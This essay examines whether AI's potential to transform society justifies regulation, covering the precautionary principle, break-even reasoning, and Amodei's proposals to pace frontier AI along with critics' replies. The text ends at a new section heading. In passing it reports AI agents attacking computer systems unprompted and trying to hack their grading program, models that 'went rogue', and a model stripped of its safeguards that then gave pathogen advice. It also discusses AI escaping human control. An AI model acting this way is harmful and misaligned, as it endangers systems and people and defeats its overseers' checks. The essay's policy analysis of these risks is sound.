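# Does AI's Potential to Transform Society Justify Regulating It?

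## What transformative AI means and how it enters arguments for regulation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people think the possibility of such a change is enough to justify regulating AI, even where AI has so far done little harm. Others answer that a large change may not be a bad one, or that lawmakers cannot write good rules for a technology whose effects they do not yet know. The disagreement has reached the US Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human cognitive ability. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety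 rules.

### General-purpose technologies and transformative AI

Long before anyone wrote about transformative AI, economists used the term "general-purpose technology" for technologies with very wide effects. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), identified three features of such a technology. It is pervasive, meaning that most of the economy comes to use it; it has a lot of room for technical improvement; and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that improving it makes inventing things that use it more worthwhile. Better computer chips, for example, made it worth designing mobile phones, and sales of phones then helped to pay for better chips. Steam power, electricity and the internet are standard examples of general-purpose technologies.

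A technology can have all three features without remaking civilisation. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a term for something bigger. He was helping the funder Open Philanthropy choose what to work on, and he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgment, he added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably be enough:

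- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology which then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-based surveillance, weapons or other technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

An AI system could count as transformative by speeding up a few important sciences, even if it lacked a human-like mind and was very bad at everything else.

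Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He also wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about the timing. In a later note, Open Philanthropy called the estimate "very contentious" and warned that by transformative AI it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "transformative technology".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the comparison with the industrial revolution was still too loose, and divided transformative AI into levels. Every level involves practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it, even one with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how many parts of life change and by how much.

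| Level | What changes | Historical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models that become an ordinary way of working with machines |
| Radically transformative | The long-run measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most economically relevant tasks |

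"Transformative AI" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term for AI with effects on the scale of electricity. Karnofsky uses it for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". Arguments about regulation generally rely on Karnofsky's sense, and it is easy to give evidence that AI resembles electricity and then draw conclusions that would follow only if it resembled industrialisation. The gap between the two is wide. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear case of a single technology causing a radical transformation alone. Such transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies, along with other changes in society. They allow that AI might be an exception, because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many of them.

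All of these definitions concern the size of a change, not whether it is good or bad. Electricity transformed life and few people regret it, so anyone who wants to regulate AI because it may be transformative has to give a further reason.

### Three grounds for regulation

Lawmakers might regulate a technology because it has already done harm, because it can do some specific dangerous thing, or because of the scale of the change it might bring. Politicians often use more than one of these grounds. When Bernie Sanders urged AI companies to pause in August 2026, his letter cited past incidents in which models at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic "went rogue", according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). It also cited researchers' use of AI to develop new viruses, an ability that somebody might misuse. When he proposed a halt to building data centres, he appealed to scale instead.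 Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* quotes his fear that Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" under way.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does most office work for less than a clerk's wage. If one of these agents breaks into a hospital's computers, the harm has a victim and a date, and investigators can work out what went wrong. If testers find that the agent can help an amateur design a pathogen, nobody has been hurt yet, but there is a specific ability to test for and a specific outcome to prevent.

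Suppose the company fixes both problems completely. The agent still does most office work for less than a clerk's wage. Millions of people may lose their jobs, governments may lose the taxes on those wages, and the agent's owners may become very powerful. The case for regulation based on scale therefore still holds, and it may even get stronger, since a safe agent will probably sell faster than a dangerous one.

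The case from scale is also much vaguer. Some of the change would be welcome, such as cheaper services and less drudgery, and no laboratory test would separate the good part from the bad. Anyone arguing from scale must therefore say which part is objectionable and how a rule could prevent it without preventing the rest.

The Sanders–Casar bill mixes these grounds. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two parts. One part covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is clearly a specific dangerous capability. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Such a system need not hurt anyone, and much of the worry about it concerns how much it would change society. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which,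 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

### The argument in five steps

Getting from "AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution" to "the government should adopt this rule" takes several premises:

1. Transformative AI is possible soon.
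2. The stakes are very large.
3. Markets and existing law will not handle them.
4. A rule available now would help.
5. Waiting would cost more than acting.

The first premise does not have to be certain, since many people who accept the second would consider Karnofsky's 10% high enough. But the stakes include benefits as well as harms, and a rule that delayed a cure for a common disease would also have very large effects. The first two premises therefore show that the decision about whether to regulate is important, but not which choice is right.

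In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson gives one reason to accept the third premise. He observed that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". Markets deal badly with such harms. Lawsuits do better, but they mostly compensate people after an injury, which is of little use if the injury is permanent and everyone shares it.

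The fourth premise requires a rule that somebody can write and enforce today, not just a general wish for oversight. The fifth is the one that politicians state most often. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) covered a bipartisan call for regulation led by Representative Don Beyer, and linked it to worries about cyberattacks and national security. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued more generally for haste on the grounds that radical change might arrive without a smaller change first as a warning. But acting early also has drawbacks, including that a mistaken rule can delay benefits and be difficult to repeal.

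People who would restrict AI development before anyone has proved harm accept all five premises. Many of them argue that the first two need less proof because of the precautionary principle. This principle holds that serious possible harm can justify action before there is scientific certainty. Those who argue from democratic consent and fair distribution object to how the second premise counts the stakes. They care who chooses the change and who gains from it, even if the overall result is good.

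Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, disagree with the advocates of restriction about the fourth premise. They doubt that anyone yet knows which substantive rules would help, and want governments to build up their expertise and powers first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the first premise because they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They also have more faith in ordinary institutions than the third premise allows.

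President Donald Trump seems to accept the first two premises entirely. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call. But he concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China, which amounts to denying the fifth premise, since on his view the greater harm would come from slowing down. Casar has met a milder form of the objection from people who oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. They may well want a rule but doubt that this one would help.

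### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The last two premises are about timing, and scholars of technology have two well-known ideas about why the timing of regulation is so hard.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law can adapt. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the gap was growing because technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape oversight altogether. This is a reason to start early and to avoid writing much technical detail into statutes, since the detail will go out of date.

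David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that in a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Parson explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only once people use it on a large scale and adjust their lives around it. By then, it has firms, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is.

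The pacing problem is distinct from the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to put in the statute during a technology's early years.

One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) noted that the European Union's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another participant called the claim that law must lag behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", adding that regulation exists to set out the values to which new technologies must conform. This objection has some merit, because a legislature can ban the use of a technology for fraud without foreseeing how that technology will develop.

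Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the dilemma real but much less severe than its strongest versions imply. Societies did clean up cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators often understood a risk even when the technology was new, because new technologies can have familiar effects. A new engine, for example, still emits familiar chemicals.

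AI looks harder to regulate. Parson listed it among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different activities, so a rule built around the name may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Parson also counted it as a success when regulation catches up later only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include irreversibility in their definition of "transformative". The historical record is therefore reassuring about AI mainly for people who already doubt that it will be transformative.

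Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by keeping options open and preferring decisions they could correct later. Parson likewise wanted controls that regulators could tighten or loosen as they learned more. These remedies don't settle whether a government should act now, but they suggest that the choice of rule matters as much as the timing.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules are a way to gather information. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Such rules directly address the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of knowledge early in a technology's development. They also impose a fairly small burden, so a person can support them even while thinking transformative AI is unlikely.

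Other rules apply only once a condition is met. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example. A company or regulator names a "tripwire capability" in advance, such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Only models with that capability must have strong and possibly expensive safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed voluntary frameworks of this kind by December 2024.

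A conditional rule is attractive because it imposes little burden if the feared capability never appears. But someone has to name the right capability beforehand and measure it honestly. That is feasible for help with a pathogen. It is much less clear what the threshold would be for a transformation of society, and a threshold set in employment or output figures might be reached only when the change was well advanced.

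Other rules restrict development or release from the start, through bans, pauses or compulsory prior approval. The Sanders–Casar bill would do all three, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. A restriction can prevent an irreversible loss that a disclosure rule would only record. But its drawbacks, including delay to the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar himself hopes for, are just as great if transformative AI was never coming. Justifying a restriction therefore requires stronger versions of all five premises than justifying a reporting duty does.

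Actual bills combine these kinds of rule. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress in early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect formalising the Trump administration's existing practice. A legislator who thinks transformative AI is possible but distant could, without contradiction, vote for the evaluations and against the approval requirement.

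## The case for restricting development before harm is proved

Governments have mostly learned to regulate technologies from accidents. Engineers study a crash, lawmakers change the rules, and later cars are safer. People who would restrict AI development now think this method will fail for some of the harms AI might do. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped somebody release an engineered plague that killed most of humanity, it would be too late to apply the lesson. Conclusive proof of the danger might come only with the disaster, or too shortly before it for anyone to act, so lawmakers who insist on proof are choosing to run the risk.

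Small island states argued for acting on climate change before harm was proved in 1991, when the science was less settled than it is today. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the remark in support of regulating AI. The paper argues that AI leaves even less room for error, since people may get only one attempt at keeping control of a superintelligent system. It adds that nuclear weapons are hard to build, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run AI. That contrast holds better for copying a finished model than for training a new frontier model, which still takes enormous data centres.

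The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, favour strict regulation even though they do not consider the chance of a large-scale AI calamity high, and consider extinction even less likely. But the argument holds only if a restriction would make the catastrophe less likely without causing something equally bad. Most of the serious disagreement is about those two conditions.

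### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has several versions, and they would permit very different amounts of AI development.

The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof by requiring anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful to show first that it is safe. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) took this position on activities whose effects are not fully understood. Druzin and colleagues would apply it to AI developers, partly because developers hold most of the information about their own products. They concede that the strong version does not yet have enough international support.

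The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong precaution is paralysing because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For instance, if a regulator bans a medical AI model, patients avoid the model's mistakes but stay exposed to their doctors' mistakes. Strong precaution would also ban frontier models in practice, since nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless in every use.

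The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a cost-sensitive version of the precautionary principle. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Governments must still work out which measures are worth taking. This version fits a duty to test AI models much more easily than it fits a ban.

Sunstein himself proposed a version limited to catastrophic harm, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. According to Druzin and colleagues, he thinks that when nobody can assign a probability to a potentially catastrophic risk, a large margin of safety makes sense and regulators need less evidence than usual. He would still have them choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin. This is a test of cost-effectiveness, which takes the goal as given. In a full cost-benefit analysis, regulators would also judge whether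 the goal was worth its cost.

Opponents of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's criticism of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues answer that he agrees with them about extinction. Both seem right, but about different risks. Sunstein's principle covers only part of what people mean by AI's potential to transform society. If AI put half of all clerks out of work, the result could be miserable, but governments could see it happening and respond. Someone who wants restrictions because of such changes needs either the cost-sensitive version of precaution or an argument that the change would be permanent.

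### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They infer that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law from its inclusion in treaties on climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has tied precaution to due diligence, so states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights invoked precaution when it found that Romania had failed to evaluate an industrial hazard seriously and to inform the public. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the human right to life obliges governments to regulate private AI developers too. They favor this route because human rights courts already exist and can hear complaints.

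Each step has some support, but the conclusion is ambitious. The paper itself cites a World Trade Organization panel which noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and a scholar who thinks it binds states only on environmental matters. A duty of due diligence might also require only serious study of the risk. The paper's safer fallback claim is that precaution permits restrictions without requiring them, and helps a government defend its AI rules against a complaint under trade law.

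### Regulating the technology as well as its uses

Lawmakers usually regulate what people do with a technology, through speed limits for cars or age limits for tobacco. A representative of IBM urged Congress to treat AI the same way, with rules for uses such as credit decisions and none for the underlying models. Arbel and colleagues call this a grave mistake. They want "systemic" regulation, which starts with a model's design and training, and they give four reasons:

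- Many risks are inherent in the technology. An AI system that can do a wide range of mental work threatens jobs wherever employers use it, even if it works perfectly.
- There are so many risks that separate laws for each would be slow and expensive to pass, and would leave gaps.
- Developers cannot guarantee that people will use a general-purpose system as intended, and a system is hard to contain once it has spread.
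- New harms will appear that nobody has foreseen, and a review of the whole system has some chance of catching them.

The strongest of these arguments is that a released system is difficult to contain. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million and removed its safeguards for about $200. The model then gave them step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A law against making the virus would still apply to the user, but the law could not restore the safeguards. The argument from inherent risk is a weaker case for requiring approval before release, because a model that passed every inspection could still threaten jobs.

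Arbel and colleagues would require companies to get a licence before developing a new system or putting one to a new use. They consider a few kinds of AI suitable for an outright ban, including recursively self-improving systems, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn. They do not want to ban AI research in general.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that delaying the most advanced AI by a year would cost the world 1 trillion dollars in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion. These are invented figures, but they show how the reasoning works. Let *r* be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe. The delay pays for itself if

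*r* × 100 trillion > 1 trillion,

that is, if *r* is more than 0.01, or one percentage point. Cutting the risk from 5% to 3.5% would save 1.5 trillion dollars on average, for a net gain of half a trillion. Cutting it from 5% to 4.5% would save only half a trillion and leave the world worse off by the same amount.

The case for a year's delay depends more on how much the delay would reduce the risk than on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely, but expects the delay to achieve nothing, should oppose it. So should someone who puts the risk at 0.8%, since even eliminating that risk would not justify the delay.

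The threshold moves with the inputs. If the delay cost 3 trillion dollars, it would have to cut the risk by three points. If the catastrophe cost 1,000 trillion, a tenth of a point would do. A loss of 100 trillion dollars is only about one year of the world's output, and human extinction would presumably be far worse, so advocates of delay can get by with quite small reductions in risk. (The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have built a formal model of the related question of how fast to adopt a technology that may turn out badly.)

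### When nobody can state the probability

The calculation is not much help if informed people disagree widely about *r*. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the same delay loses $0.9 trillion at the lowest estimate and gains $4 trillion at the highest.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that this kind of uncertainty is a reason not to regulate. They said that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to forecast. Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that their principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He notes that governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities,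 but admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk, if only roughly. He breaks extinction into parts that have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks, which gives some evidence about whether it could surpass them generally. Existing AI systems and corporations have pursued goals their makers did not intend. Invasive species, and humans themselves, have driven less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates together.

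But multiplying the probabilities also multiplies any errors in them. Chances of 50%, 20% and 30% give an overall risk of 3%, whereas halving each gives about 0.4%. With the figures used above, a year's delay might be worthwhile at the higher risk but could not be at the lower one. Tokson also relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If that were right, a year's delay would need to remove only a tenth of the risk to be worthwhile. Arbel and colleagues, Tokson among them, are more careful about such surveys, noting that their questions and methods differ.

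When no estimate is good enough, Tokson and his co-authors recommend "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. If the world continues developing AI, the worst case in the example is a loss of 100 trillion dollars. If a delay made the catastrophe impossible, the worst case would be the delay's cost of 1 trillion dollars. Maximin therefore favours delay and doesn't require any probabilities.

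But few real policies make a catastrophe impossible. If one could still happen after the delay, the worst case is a loss of 101 trillion dollars, and maximin favours pressing ahead. Maximin produces this absurd result because it ignores likelihood, so cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would count for nothing. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, which is sensible but isn't strictly maximin. He could reply that regulators need consider only plausible worst cases, and that good rules can make a disaster implausible. But deciding what counts as plausible requires a rough judgment of probability.

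Maximin therefore supports a restriction only if there is reason to think it would come close to preventing the disaster. Otherwise, lawmakers still have to ask how much risk a given delay would remove.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies, including his own, must improve their models more slowly. This went further than his position three months earlier, when he wanted mandatory testing, possibly followed by more aggressive rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

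Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR later found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

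Amodei's case therefore rests on a warning sign as well as on speculation. He also addresses the size of *r*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying control on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the relevant failures, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

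The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
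- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
- Government would pace the frontier of AI more generally.

Anthropic's CEO would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Some of his proposals overlap with bills in Congress. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further.

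Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz quotes Amodei defending this as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

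In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting periods but estimated that they would gain little time. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected the effect of each measure with their model of AI progress. Their projections are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
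| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The postponement achieves so little in the model because the company's other research continues. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

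The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculated that if six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Even that estimate may be too high, since Lifland's model produces a delay of only weeks.

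A short delay would also cost less. At 1 trillion dollars a year, two months would cost about 170 billion and would need to cut the risk by only 0.17 points to be worth it. The critics mainly doubt that anyone could do much in two months. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown. Amodei thinks careful companies and sensible rules can make the risk "very small", but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Nobody has shown how long the research will take. If Lifland is right, Amodei's measures are useful mainly as practice for a longer slowdown.

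Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop even if its competitors do not, on the moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay its destruction. This is convincing if the company's stopping would delay the outcome. If OpenAI and others carried on, the benefit might be slight, although a leading company's withdrawal could alarm governments into acting. A law that bound every American developer would avoid this problem within the United States. It would also partly answer Dave Karpf (2026), who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning.

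### Whether delay could cause a catastrophe

Transformative AI might also help prevent disasters, such as a lethal pandemic or an asteroid strike, and Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, the worst case of delay is also catastrophic, and maximin no longer gives a clear answer.

Arbel and colleagues reply that regulators could relax the rules in an emergency. They anticipate the objection that research held back for years could not catch up in time, and answer that a marginal gain in readiness for uncertain threats cannot justify having no regulation. This is a fair answer to someone who opposes every rule, but it is less effective against someone who opposes a long pause, because such a pause might greatly reduce readiness.

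They also argue that humanity should take the safer route even if a miraculous future is more likely than extinction, since later generations can always speed up. That is true for humanity as a whole, but it does not help people who die in the meantime. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

The break-even calculation can take account of this objection. Suppose a year's delay raises the chance of some other catastrophe of the same size by 0.3 percentage points, because AI is not there to prevent it. To be worthwhile, the delay must then cut the risk from AI by more than 1.3 points. The added risk from asteroids is tiny, because large impacts are so rare. The added risk from pandemics could be considerable, though AI may also make pandemics more likely by helping people to engineer them. The objection applies most to long, general delays, and hardly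 at all to a rule that leaves medical AI alone and restricts only the use of new models to build their successors.

### Restraint and international competition

If the United States slows down and China does not, a restriction may change who builds the most dangerous systems but not whether they are built. Supporters of restrictions have to take this seriously, because a less careful developer in the lead could make *r* negative. Amodei accepts much of this argument and rejects a full pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic has said that democracies must lead in developing and deploying it.

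His answer is to slow China as well. Democratic countries have a large lead in computing power, which American export controls on chips help protect. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and thinks the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

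Arbel and colleagues doubt that a country would lose the AI race by restricting development. When they wrote, China and the European Union had both done substantially more than the United States to regulate it. They also think that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control, and that every country is safer if AI systems follow human goals. This is a good reply to a government that believes the danger is real, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still want to win the race, and it may be right about ordinary military uses of AI.

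The objection matters more the longer the restriction lasts. A country with a lead of some months can wait 60 days and stay ahead, especially if it is also denying chips to its rival. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, but he concedes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long" and that a slowdown on that scale probably requires an agreement with China. He hopes that an American pause would show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without falling behind. Any agreement would also need a way to check that both sides were keeping to it, a difficulty that Amodei acknowledges in his own plan for global coordination.

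## The case from democratic consent and fair distribution

Some people would want governments to control advanced AI even if it could never cause a catastrophe and there were no case for delaying it as a precaution. AI on the scale of the industrial revolution would change what work people do, how others regard them and how much power they have. On this view, the people whose lives would change should have a say in whether and how that happens, even if the result would probably be good.

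The consent claim is that a few companies should not make so large a decision for everyone else. The distribution claim is that the gains from AI should reach the people it harms. Either demand can be met without the other. A dictator could introduce AI against everyone's wishes but share the profits equally. A country could also approve AI by 60% to 40% in an honest referendum and leave the 40% out of work.

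### Consent to a change that affects everyone

People ordinarily consent to a technology by buying it, but when an employer buys an AI agent to replace office clerks, the clerks have no part in the deal. People also cannot always choose whether to use AI. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a young man who complained that Google runs an AI query whenever he searches for something: "I have no option to not use it." People who do use AI do not necessarily approve of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans were using AI even as their opinions of it got worse.

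In political philosophy, the "all-affected principle" holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, this is far too broad. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but they should not get a vote because the choice is hers. Supporters of democratic consent therefore have to explain why building transformative AI is not similarly the company's own choice. Their best answer is that nobody could avoid the consequences. For example, a clerk who loses a job to automation can look for one at another firm, but that would not help if every firm automated.

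Consent also has to mean a collective decision through elections and legislatures, because if every person had to agree, a single refusal would stop everything. So the argument supports a way of deciding but does not guarantee any particular decision. If Congress debated superintelligence openly and then authorised it, the demand for consent would be met, even if the results were bad.

The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories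 included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and tens of thousands of people have since signed.

The second condition would keep the prohibition in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it was safe. Some signatories may not have meant to go that far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only the first condition. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, cares more about the second, and complained that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". A law would have to specify whether 51% was enough, which country's public counted, and whether a poll would do.

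Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is more concerned with who already holds power. In a speech on 19 November 2026, reported in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026), he said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, which he called a democratic deficit. He said that people discussing the chance that AI will bring down civilisation should ask "who decides what chances we take?" Even if a break-even calculation favours a gamble, it does not follow that a company's directors are entitled to take it on everyone's behalf.

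Türk's figure does not prove his point by itself, because regulators can closely supervise a concentrated industry, as they do the two companies that build most of the world's large airliners. His complaint that there are "no common rules to pace or steer AI development" matters more, because it concerns accountability and not just ownership. According to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), he said in September that delay in governing AI "only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers". Opponents of regulation reply that strict rules may entrench those companies.

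People never voted directly on whether to adopt electricity or the internet, but elected governments made many decisions about both as they spread, and voters could respond to the effects as they appeared. In a sense, people consented gradually. Few people now wish they had voted on either technology directly. A referendum on electricity in 1880, when most people knew little about it except that it could kill, might have delayed it for decades. This is a good argument against holding a referendum on every invention.

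If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the public can consent to it gradually through ordinary politics, as it did with electricity, and companies need no special permission in advance. If a company could build superintelligence within a few years, and nobody could undo it afterwards, there would be no time for gradual consent. The consent argument therefore justifies a prohibition in advance only if the change AI brings is fast or hard to reverse, though it need not be catastrophic.

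### State governments that treat AI as unavoidable

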